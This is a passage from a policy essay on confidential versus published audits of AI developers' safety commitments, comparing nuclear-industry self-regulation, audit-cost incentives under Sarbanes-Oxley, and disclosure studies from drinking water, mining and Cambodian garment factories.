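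INPO describes its methods in NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention*. It has 22 members, about 375 staff including employees on loan, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies. In 2025 it expected to borrow another 650 people from the industry for short assignments.

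INPO makes a major visit to each plant about every two years. Beforehand, it analyses the plant's operating data. During the visit, a team of INPO staff and experts from other plants watches people work and puts control-room crews through simulated emergencies. The team compares what it sees with a common set of standards. It scores the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and tells the company's chief executive the results at an exit meeting. INPO expects the company to correct every weakness, and verifies that it has.

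If a company refuses, INPO's chief executive can approach the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Suspension could be expensive because, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), companies that buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, must belong to INPO.

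INPO's reports are confidential, but several outsiders learn at least part of the result:

| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| The plant's owner | The full report and the score |
| Chief executives of other operators | Each company's score, at a closed yearly meeting |
| NEIL | The evaluation reports |
| NRC inspectors stationed at the plant | The report, which they may read but not take away |
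| The public | Nothing about individual plants |

INPO's yearly meeting became famous through Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the organization's first years. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive's account of the meeting from that book. INPO's president showed the scores on a screen, company by company, starting with the companies rated one, whose executives got praise and a plaque. By the time he reached those rated four and five, and the frank discussion of their problems, their executives were "feeling rather uneasy to say the least". The chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". He attributed its success to ego, since everyone in the room had risen to the top of a major company and wanted to be rated one.

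Rees also read dozens of INPO's early evaluation reports and found them strangely tactful. At the time, INPO sent each report to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Chief executives worried about the risks of such reports, so INPO's evaluators were "pulling their punches". INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who became its chief executive, said in 2010 that discussions had become more open and candid.

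Rees, unlike Ellis, had no interest in making the candour argument, and his account is the best evidence for it. The wording became less frank even when the audience was only fellow operators. INPO kept both candour and the pressure of shame by showing competitors the score but not the text.

Taylor and Wolak also take their account of INPO's best-known success from Rees. INPO found that managers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant would not enforce its standards, and found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met him in private, but the next evaluation was still bad. INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised senior management, and the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and safety improved.

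INPO did not do this alone, however. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The top managers left only the following year, by which time the company was losing money every day the plant stood idle.

INPO's international counterpart is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident. INPO represents American companies in WANO and runs its Atlanta centre, one of four worldwide. The centre's members include operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, China and the United Arab Emirates. WANO's teams judge plants by standards they share with INPO.

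The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant belonged to WANO when a tsunami led to three meltdowns there in 2011. Fukushima needed an audit of whether the plant's design was adequate to survive such a wave, but WANO's reviews in those years focused much more on how people ran a plant.

### What the safety record can prove

American nuclear power did become more reliable and, by most measures, safer. Taylor and Wolak report that reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. They cite an estimate by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell that unplanned shutdowns became less likely after Three Mile Island, with the largest improvement at the plants that had been most at risk. INPO's index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. No American plant has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since.

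It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare with, and several other things changed at the same time. The NRC inspected more often, and in the late 1980s its closer monitoring led to shutdowns that lasted years, as David and colleagues note. A few large companies bought up plants and ran them using common procedures. Some state regulators began to reward owners for keeping reactors running.

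One of these rival explanations has good evidence. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied the sale of about half the country's reactors to independent power producers. She compared changes in safety at sold and unsold plants, and found that safety improved after the sale and the end of price regulation. Since both groups of plants belonged to INPO, membership cannot explain the difference.

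INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO began special reviews of such leaks the following year.

The secrecy also kept safety information from the public. GAO found that over two years the NRC had dropped about twelve public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Some years earlier, the NRC had cut back one of its own inspection programmes because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations. If a government agency does less because of a private auditor, the public can end up knowing less than it would have without the audit.

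### Whether AI developers are in the same position

An operator that ignored INPO knew that the NRC could close its plant. INPO had no such power, but it committed to making sure the NRC heard about any violation of federal rules it learned of. From 1990, the NRC required its resident inspectors to read every INPO evaluation. The two bodies are still on good terms. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) shows the NRC's chair, David Wright, as a guest at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the industry's self-regulation unusually effective, but stresses that federal regulators are an important check on it.

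AI developers may face something similar. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. If that is right, the government can stop a developer, but the developer cannot tell whether ignoring its auditor would affect the government's decision. The Accord also doesn't require auditors to report uncorrected failures to the government.

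Nuclear operators also expected to suffer for each other's accidents. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Countries can get electricity from other sources, so one accident could have ended the whole industry. Several European governments decided to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima. Federal law also required about $660 million of cover against damage outside a plant, according to Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987). Private insurers provided part of it, and reactor owners would pay the rest after an accident, even one at somebody else's reactor.

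Taylor and Wolak explain that banks never built an INPO of their own because people regard finance as essential, which limits the backlash after a crisis, and because a bank can make a lot of money from a risk that pays off. Electricity companies with regulated revenues had much less to gain from risk. AI developers look more like the banks. A disaster at one developer could lead to strict rules for all of them, but it could also send that developer's customers to the others, and no law makes Google pay for damage done by one of xAI's models.

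Competition would also create practical problems for an AI version of INPO. OpenAI seems unlikely to lend its best engineers to Anthropic's auditors for 18 months, as nuclear operators do for INPO. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) warn that cooperation between AI companies can raise antitrust concerns, though they think third-party auditing avoids several of these. INPO judges every plant by the same standards, but each AI developer writes its own framework, so if chief executives saw one another's compliance scores, the easiest way to earn the top score would be to promise less.

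Defenders of confidential audits reply that the nuclear industry created many of these conditions itself. It set up the yearly meeting, wrote the common standards and gave its insurer the reports, and AI companies could do the same. Every major developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, according to an article in Lawfare, and the Accord companies have promised minimum standards for their controls. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommends that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, and suggests that a mutual insurer could help AI companies regulate themselves. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary safety schemes can serve an important function.

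Thomas (2026) reports that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have called for an industry body under federal supervision, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body might work well, but supporting it means partly accepting that confidential audits alone are not enough, because it would add federal supervision.

Defenders can also cite Hausman's finding that reactors became safer after their owners entered competitive markets as evidence that competition need not make companies careless. But a reactor's owner loses revenue when it shuts down unexpectedly, and so has a commercial reason to prevent faults. An AI company can keep earning revenue from a model with a weak safeguard against misuse for as long as nobody exploits the weakness.

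The narrower claim that many repairs need no outside pressure survives most of these objections. A developer that learns one of its monitors has left can appoint another within days. Holding back a finished model for three months is harder, and much closer to what INPO demanded of Philadelphia Electric. The company's managers held out through repeated bad evaluations and left only after the NRC had closed the plant.

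## The view that the cost of being audited motivates compliance

INPO's bad evaluations mostly embarrassed Philadelphia Electric, while the shutdown ordered by the NRC cost it money every day. On the view that audit costs motivate compliance, an audit can put financial pressure on a company without a regulator's help, because passing costs less than failing.

The cost of being audited is a weaker motive for compliance than it looks, because companies bear much of that cost whether or not they keep their promises, and a company that finds a voluntary audit too expensive can stop buying it.

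### What an audit costs

An auditor's fee usually rises with the hours worked. Homewood and colleagues also count the company's own staff time: senior managers negotiate the terms, engineers sit through interviews, and lawyers watch which documents the auditor sees. This takes longer if several teams hold parts of the records. Hiring two firms, such as an accountant and an evaluation organisation, means more contracts to draw up.

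The auditor's fee may be only half of what an audit costs a company. The best figures are for spending under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and requires the larger companies to have an outside auditor check that assessment. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites an older survey in which auditors' fees made up almost half of what these larger companies spent on complying with Section 404. The rest went on expenses such as staff, software and travel, some of which the companies needed anyway. GAO warns that such figures may miss the hours staff spend answering auditors' questions and looking for documents.

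An AI developer might lose more from delay than from any fee. Suppose a new model would earn $30 million in profit a month. If competitors win the customers during a two-week wait for the auditor, the developer loses about $14 million.

Each kind of cost has a part that every company pays and a part that only a failing company pays:

| Cost | With a clean audit | Extra after a failure |
|---|---|---|
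| Auditor's fee | Planning, interviews, a first sample | Larger samples, a retest of the repair |
| Staff time | Interviews, finding records | Explaining what went wrong |
| Legal work | Confidentiality terms, control of documents | Disputes over findings, advice on liability |
| Delay | A release waits for the auditor | A release waits for the repair |
| Repeat audits | The next scheduled audit | Additional audits, or earlier ones |

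Only the costs in the right-hand column give a company a financial reason to comply. A motorist pays the garage the same inspection fee whether her brakes are good or bad, so the fee gives her no reason to repair them, though the cost of failing the inspection might.

Let *c* be the cost of keeping a commitment, *A* the price of an audit, *p* the chance that the auditor detects a broken commitment, and *F* the extra cost of failing the audit. Complying costs *c* + *A*, and not complying costs *A* + *pF* on average. The company pays *A* either way, so complying saves it money only if *c* is less than *pF*. A high fee can even do harm if it comes out of the safety team's budget and leaves less money for safeguards.

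This calculation leaves out the habit of preparing for audits and assumes the company cares only about money. Many managers would keep a safety promise even if it lost the company money, but audit costs aren't needed to explain why those managers comply.

### When failing makes the audit dearer

A hypothetical developer spends $4 million a year to keep its commitment and $2 million on an audit, including staff time. If it breaks the commitment, the auditor has a 60% chance of noticing, in which case the developer pays for another $1.5 million of testing.

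Complying costs the company $6 million, made up of $4 million for compliance and $2 million for the audit. Breaking the commitment costs an average of $2.9 million, made up of the same $2 million audit and a 60% chance of paying $1.5 million for extra testing, so the company breaks it. It would do the same if it also had to spend the $4 million on compliance once caught, because the average cost would rise only to $5.3 million. Extra testing alone would change the decision only if it cost more than about $6.7 million (4 ÷ 0.6), which is over three times the price of the audit.

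If a failure also brings three further audits, failing costs 1.5 + 3 × 2 = $7.5 million, and breaking the commitment costs 2 + 0.6 × 7.5 = $6.5 million on average. Complying is now cheaper by $0.5 million.

Complying is only slightly cheaper for the company than breaking its promise, and only if the auditor is good enough at detecting violations. Once the chance of detection falls below about 53%, breaking the promise becomes cheaper. Sampling only five user reports gave a 41% chance of detection, at which breaking the promise costs about $5.1 million, even with three further audits to follow. Saving money on the sample can therefore cancel the deterrent effect of repeat audits.

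### When failing brings more audits

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington published a well-known model in which regulators inspect past offenders more often. He was trying to explain why companies complied with American environmental law much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw and its penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

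In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts companies into two groups. It inspects the lenient group rarely and fines it lightly, and it inspects the strict group often and fines it heavily. If the regulator catches a company in the lenient group breaking a rule, it moves the company to the strict group, and the company can return by complying. Companies in the lenient group therefore risk both a fine and a move to the strict group, so they may comply even if compliance costs more than the fine they expect to pay now. The regulator can get the same deterrence from fewer inspections because it concentrates them on companies with a bad record.

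Private audits differ from Harrington's model, in which the regulator pays for the inspections and companies dislike the strict group because of the fines there. A private auditor cannot fine anyone, so the threat of more audits can work only if the audits themselves are expensive or unpleasant enough, as they are in the worked example.

The model has had some laboratory testing. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had participants move between two such groups according to their record. Compliance changed less sharply than it would have if everyone had calculated perfectly, which is consistent with people responding to incentives but making mistakes. Some companies would therefore probably miscalculate under a scheme that relies on a margin as thin as half a million in six million.

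*Regulatory dealing* offers an alternative to Harrington's explanation for the puzzle. In it, the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. A company might then comply because of a bargain with its regulator, and a private auditor may have no power to offer such a bargain.

More frequent audits may also backfire. *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) showed that a company that can influence how easy it is to inspect may respond to frequent inspections by choosing less transparent technology, and could end up polluting more. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect. An AI developer that expects constant audits could similarly hold more of its safety discussions by telephone and keep fewer logs. If Heyes is right, a failed audit should lead to a more thorough audit before it leads to several more of the same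 kind.

The White House Accord has no reported rule about what follows a failed audit. Some newer AI audits include frequent tests. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company that includes quarterly retesting. If every customer gets the same four tests a year, the tests may catch more failures, but their cost gives customers no reason to avoid failing.

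### The option of leaving

The example so far assumes that the invented company cannot leave the scheme. In a voluntary scheme, it can cancel the audit, drop the commitment and save both the $4 million and the $2 million. Leaving also has costs, such as lost customers or a quarrel with the government, which the company will compare with the cost of staying. In the table, all figures are in millions of dollars, and a failure still brings extra testing and three further audits.

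| Case | Comply | Break the promise | Leave | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is cheap | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | leaves |
| Leaving is expensive | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | stays and complies |
| Leaving is expensive, but the audit's price doubles to 4 | 8 | 12.1 | 7 | leaves |

The last case is a problem for the view that audits should be expensive in order to motivate compliance. Doubling the price of an audit makes breaking the promise far more expensive, because the company would have to buy three more audits at the new price. But it also adds $2 million to the bill of a fully compliant company, which causes that company to leave.

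The cost of leaving therefore limits how far the cost of an audit can motivate compliance. A complying company stays only if the audit's price is below the cost of leaving minus the cost of complying, which is 7 − 4 = $3 million when leaving is expensive. The price must also be above about $1.7 million, or three repeats will not deter a company from breaking its promise. The scheme works at prices between those two figures. When leaving costs only $5 million, the maximum price falls to $1 million, which is less than the minimum needed for deterrence, so no price works.

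Raising the cost of failing is safer than raising the price of every audit, because a company that expects to pass does not mind how many repeat audits would follow a failure. But a company could sign up, break its promise, and leave only if the auditor catches it, so that it never pays for the repeat audits. If leaving costs $7 million, this plan costs 2 + 0.6 × 7 = $6.2 million on average, slightly more than complying. If leaving costs $6.5 million, the plan costs $5.9 million, which is less than complying, so the company would break its promise. Requiring ten repeat audits would not change this, because the company would leave before they began. A contract that commits the company to several years of audits would help, as would customers who notice that a developer left just after its auditor visited.

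Nobody knows what consequences a company would face for leaving the Accord. Because the Accord is not legally binding, they would be political and commercial. The company could expect brief bad press and perhaps a worse relationship with the US government. A developer may also be able to leave gradually, by rewriting its commitment to require less.

Governments could make leaving more costly without making audits compulsory. Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits of the AI services they buy, especially for health and defence. A developer with large government contracts would then lose them if it left. But some developers don't sell to governments, and some sell so little that they would have few customers to lose. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritise business customers or even releasing its systems.

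### Paying for an audit to show good faith

A company may buy an audit because it is expensive. The economist Michael Spence used education to explain this logic in 1973. Employers cannot see which applicants are able, but able students can earn a degree with less effort. If a degree is hard enough for the others to earn, only able students will get one, and employers can sensibly pay graduates more even if the degree taught them nothing.

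Suppose two AI developers make the same safety promise, which costs $4 million to keep. The careful developer already keeps it for its own reasons, and the careless one does not. Customers prefer a developer that has hired an auditor, and this preference is worth $5 million a year to the developer. An audit costs the careful developer $2 million, so it buys one. If a failed audit leads to three more, the careless developer expects to pay $6.5 million in total, so it does not hire an auditor, and customers can tell the two developers apart.

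If a failure adds only the $1.5 million of testing, the careless developer expects to pay $2.9 million for a benefit worth $5 million. It therefore hires an auditor too, and customers cannot tell the two developers apart. A high fee would not help, because both developers would pay it. As with deterrence, the extra cost to the company that breaks its promise is what matters.

Even a signal that works may not change anyone's behaviour. When customers' preference is worth $5 million, the careless developer goes without an audit and stays careless. If that preference were worth $8 million, the developer would want an audit, and it would comply because complying would cost $6 million while risking failure would cost $6.5 million. Signalling makes a careless developer comply only when the reward exceeds the combined cost of the audit and compliance.

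An audit sends no signal, however much it costs, unless somebody outside the company knows about it. Homewood and colleagues think that a developer which seeks audits proactively may build a stronger reputation in the long term. The Accord's signatories have less opportunity to do this because all six promised to hire an auditor by the same date. Hiring one sets a signatory apart from companies that did not sign, but not from the other five.

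### What happens to audit fees after a failure

No published study appears to have measured whether the cost of audits affects how well AI developers keep their safety commitments. Homewood et al. and Brundage et al. discuss cost but do not measure this effect. The closest evidence is from financial audits, where weak controls make an audit more expensive.

Auditors have a reason to charge more when a company's financial controls are weak, because they cannot rely on those controls to catch errors and have to check more of the transactions themselves. *Evidence on the Audit Risk Model* (Hogan and Wilkins, 2008) compared 284 American companies that disclosed weak controls with 6,451 others in the same industries. In the year before the disclosure, the companies with weak controls paid about 35% more, after allowing for differences such as size, debt and profitability. For an otherwise average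 company, that meant a fee of about $395,000 instead of $294,000. Fees were about 41% higher for companies with serious weaknesses and 23% higher for those with lesser ones, though the gap between these two groups was only just distinguishable from chance.

Auditors charged these fees before the disclosure, so they can apparently raise the bill without any publicity. The theory can only apply to private audits if this is true. Changing auditors did not appear to avoid the surcharge. Companies normally get a discount in their first two years with a new auditor, but those with weak controls paid an especially large premium.

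The surcharge also lasts. *An intertemporal analysis of audit fees and section 404 material weaknesses* followed fees from 2004 to 2007 and found that they fell only gradually after a company repaired its controls. Three years later, these companies still paid 19% more than companies that had never failed. Failing again nearly doubled the surcharge. A slow decline makes failure more expensive, but it also weakens the incentive to repair, because the company keeps paying part of the surcharge even after it fixes its controls.

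These surcharges are small. In the worked example, 35% of a $2 million audit is $0.7 million. Even if the company paid that for four years, the total would be $2.8 million, or about $1.7 million after allowing for the 60% chance of detection, compared with $4 million to keep the commitment. AI safeguards may well cost far more than financial controls, in which case a surcharge of this size would matter even less. It could still persuade a company to keep cheap commitments, such as filling a vacant post or holding a quarterly meeting.

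Hogan and Wilkins could not tell whether auditors did more work for risky clients or just charged them more. The company pays the same either way, but only extra work finds more failures. Accounting Today's *Audit fee increases don't lead to better audit quality, says study* reports research by Lili Sun, Michael Ettredge and Matthew Sherwood on fee increases linked to the controls audit. Fees rose by an average of 107.8% at the smaller companies subject to that audit and 86.4% at the largest, but the audits did not necessarily get better.

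Fees also rose for reasons unrelated to control failures. Between 2003 and 2005, according to CFO, audit and related fees rose 66% at companies subject to Section 404 and 42% at companies that did not yet have to comply. Hogan and Wilkins partly avoid this problem by adjusting for the year and comparing companies within an industry. But neither they nor the study of later fees tested whether companies repaired controls to reduce their audit fees.

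### Companies that left the stock market's rules

Some companies can escape the expensive audits that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires. An American company with few enough registered shareholders can stop filing reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, while its shares keep trading in a less regulated market. Investors call this "going dark". The limit is usually 300 registered shareholders, but a bank that holds shares for thousands of clients counts as one.

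*Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) studied about 480 companies that did this between 1998 and 2004. Around 300 of them left in 2003 and 2004, and the paper attributes most of the surge to the Act. Managers usually blamed the cost of reporting. Leuz told Knowledge at Wharton that some smaller companies put the cost of complying with the Act at up to $500,000 each. The companies that left tended to be small and to have poor results, which fits the idea that they could no longer afford to comply.

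But Leuz and colleagues also found signs that some insiders wanted to escape scrutiny. Shares fell by about 10% on average when a company announced that it was going dark. They point out that this might happen even if leaving was sensible, because investors could take the announcement as a sign that the business was in worse shape than they had thought. But companies with weak governance and plenty of spare cash were more likely to leave, and their shares fell further. Few of the companies that went dark afterwards published even information that was cheap to provide, such as reports on their own websites. A company that left only to save money would have had little reason to withhold it.

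*An examination of the impact of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on the attractiveness of U.S. capital markets for foreign firms* found that foreign companies that gave up their American registration also had weaker governance than those that stayed, and that compliance costs were a lesser motive for leaving. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, conclude that the companies left because they no longer needed outside money to grow.

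This weakens the case for using audit costs to motivate compliance. If the pattern holds for AI, an expensive audit will tend to drive away the developers that most need one, since they gain the most from escaping it. Needing outside money seems to have kept companies from leaving. That need might also restrain a young AI company that has to raise billions from investors who care about audits, but it would have less effect on one that funds its models from an advertising business.

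The problem is worse for AI than this comparison suggests. American law let companies deregister only if they had few registered shareholders, so large public companies generally had to stay registered and pay for audits, whereas no such rule keeps the largest AI developers in the Accord.

### The burden on small developers

Some audit costs, such as negotiating the contract and explaining the systems to the auditor, are about the same whether a developer employs 50 people or 5,000. In 2006, Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported GAO figures showing that listed American companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents.

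GAO's 2025 report found that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from the outside check on internal controls by growing too large. The fees then levelled off. GAO's sample of 96 companies is too small to represent the whole market, but other research GAO reviewed also found that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Large companies can afford better control systems, which give the auditor less to do.

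Suppose a developer is a quarter the size of the one in the worked example. Keeping its commitment costs $1 million, and leaving the scheme costs $1.75 million. If the audit still costs $2 million, complying costs $3 million in total, so the developer leaves. It would stay only if the audit cost less than $0.75 million. An audit price that puts useful pressure on a large developer can therefore cause a small one to leave even if it was keeping its commitment.

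Desai, whose company Schellman sells this kind of audit, warns that a process too expensive for smaller companies would leave gaps across the market. Homewood and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the cost, such as appointing one employee to deal with the auditor and doing an internal check first. A small developer could also buy a narrower audit, but that audit would be more likely to miss a failure to comply.

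Congress exempted smaller listed companies from outside audits of their financial controls. GAO examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the 44 others. The sample is small and does not show that the exemption caused the difference, since small companies may have weaker controls anyway. An exemption based on size would be riskier for AI, because a company with few employees and little revenue can still build a dangerous model.

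## The view that results must be published

The price of an audit puts pressure only on the company that pays it. Advocates of publication want the results to reach the people a broken promise could hurt, since those people have the most reason to insist that the company keep its promise.

Supporters of publication argue first that if a model helps somebody spread a disease, most of the victims will never have dealt with the developer. The directors who read a private audit look after the company first, and may accept a risk that people outside it would refuse.

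Outsiders also can't reward a developer for keeping its commitments if they can't tell whether it has. The two developers in the signalling example made the same promise, which costs $4 million a year to keep. If customers can't tell which of them keeps it, the careful developer just has higher costs than the careless one. Engineers choosing an employer and investors choosing a company have the same difficulty.

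Announcing only that a company passed would solve just part of this problem. Outsiders also need to know what the auditor examined and how, so they can judge whether the audit was thorough.

### What outsiders could learn about the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to check AI companies' promises from outside. It covers the fifteen companies that signed the White House pledges in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024.

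Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the pledges. One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model, and another is whether it offers rewards to people who report flaws. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

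The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the abstract puts the average at 17%. The body of the paper gives 22.9%, which is the average if Palantir earned all three points instead of none. The next weakest commitment, at 34%, was to encourage outsiders to report flaws. The best score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got those points without doing anything because they make neither.

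These scores measure what companies have published, so a company that kept a commitment without writing about it scores the same as one that didn't keep it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security that never wrote about it would score zero on protecting its model weights without having broken a promise. A company could also earn a point by describing a programme that barely exists.

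A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction on some commitments than on others. A company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, but a reward for reporting flaws is useless unless people know about it. Half the companies still scored zero on the reward commitment. One of them, Salesforce, claimed credit for its existing reward scheme but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems, which an auditor could have found out by asking.

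Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it, in a form that others can verify. They single out Anthropic for a web page that lists its actions alongside its promises, though they do not treat the page as proof that the company kept those promises.

### Why a company might publish without being told to

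Outsiders could assume the worst about a company that says nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if outsiders do this, almost every company will choose to publish, an effect called unravelling.

Suppose auditors have scored three companies at 90, 60 and 30 out of 100. Outsiders know the three scores but not which company got which. A company can publish its score or keep quiet, but it cannot lie.

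| Companies still silent | What outsiders assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 60 and 30 | 60, the average of all three | The company with 90 |
| 60 and 30 | 45 | The company with 60 |
| 30 | 30 | Nobody |

The best company publishes because it doesn't want outsiders to mistake it for an average one. That lowers the average score of the silent companies to 45, so the middle company publishes too. The worst company can stay silent, but outsiders know its score anyway. If AI audits worked like this, nobody would need a rule requiring publication.

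The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether an audit took place. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of having been audited. Some good companies are then silent because they have nothing to publish, and a company with a bad report can hide among them. The companies that scored 90 and 60 still publish if they have a report, but outsiders estimate that silent companies score 52.5 on average. The company that scored 30 therefore gains 22.5 points by keeping quiet. If only one company in ten had been audited, the estimate would rise to almost 59, and outsiders could infer hardly anything from silence.

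The announced deadline for the six White House Accord companies to hire an auditor makes silence from any of them harder to excuse.

Unravelling also fails when outsiders can't tell a demanding audit from an easy one. The company with 30 can then buy an easy audit and publish a pass. All three companies publish good results, and outsiders go back to assuming 60 for each. This is a serious problem for AI, where a high score may only mean that the company promised very little.

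Publishing can also harm a company, for example by creating legal risk. If that harm is equivalent to losing 20 points, the company with 90 still publishes, because it gains 30. The company with 60 would gain only 15, so it stays silent along with the worst.

Finally, outsiders have to notice when a company withholds its audit results. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a salesman whose chart makes one model of furnace look cheap to run. A careful buyer wonders what the salesman left out, but many buyers look only at the chart.

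Where unravelling fails to make companies publish their audit results, a rule can require them to. The rule can be a law or a promise the company makes before the audit begins. The timing matters because a company that decides after reading the report will tend to publish only good results.

### Water, mines and clothing factories

Other industries have had to publish their failures for years, so researchers have been able to measure what publication does.

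Since the late 1990s, American law has required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on water quality that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to every household, while smaller ones only have to make it available. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead compared how violations changed in the two groups in Massachusetts. Their full paper, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, covers 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, the large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years. Having to mail the reports cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

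A later nationwide study found a similar effect but raised doubts about the reason for it. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) followed 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. Health violations fell by about a third, and the improvement lasted at least four years. But suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income, education, race or politics, which would be unexpected if angry customers had caused the change. Customers also could not easily buy their tap water elsewhere. Baker and colleagues think it more likely that preparing the reports led suppliers to improve their processes, though they could not test this.

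That complicates the case for publication, because the suppliers might have learned just as much from a confidential report. But they had been reporting violations to the authorities for years before the rule, so having to tell customers seems to have made them act.

The mining industry is a cleaner test of whether the audience matters. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress then required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The government had already been publishing the same records on a website for a decade, but few people visited it, and compiling one owner's record across all its mines took some effort.

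*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of the 151 affected owners with other American mines. Inspectors' citations fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

The disaster itself might have frightened listed companies more than others. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found no difference between the two groups. They also found that when an owner reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its shares fell by 0.41% on average. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as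 much after such a report as when the danger appeared only on the government's website.

For AI, this suggests that where a company publishes its audit results may matter as much as how much it publishes. A hundred-page audit report that only specialists read could have less effect than one sentence in a filing that investors read.

However, all three American studies are about breaches of the law. Government inspectors could already fine a mine owner, so the 11% is what publication added to a system with penalties. We cannot infer from it how well publication would work without penalties.

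Inspections of Cambodian clothing factories offer a closer comparison to the choice between private and public audits. Since 2001 a programme run by the International Labour Organization has sent inspectors on unannounced visits to check factories on about 405 points, such as pay, overtime and machine safety. Until November 2006 the programme named the factories that were still breaking rules after a second visit. It then stopped naming them but kept inspecting.

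Ang, Brown and colleagues analysed 1,154 of these inspections in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*. Factories improved more slowly once the results were private. Where the main buyer had no public commitment to social responsibility, compliance fell, though not to its original level. So the audits seem to have preserved much of the earlier progress, even though hardly anyone outside the factory knew the results.

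Some of the slowdown could have occurred because factories had less left to improve. Average compliance was higher in the private years, at 89% against 83%, probably because factories that joined later were better to begin with.

Publication resumed in 2014 in a different form. The programme posted every factory's results on 21 basic issues, such as whether emergency exits were unlocked, and named the worst factories overall. Robertson (2019) found in *Lights On* that compliance on the 21 issues improved compared with issues that stayed private. The worst factories did not improve and fell further behind the rest. Many of them were small and struggling to stay in business, so they may have lacked the money to fix anything.

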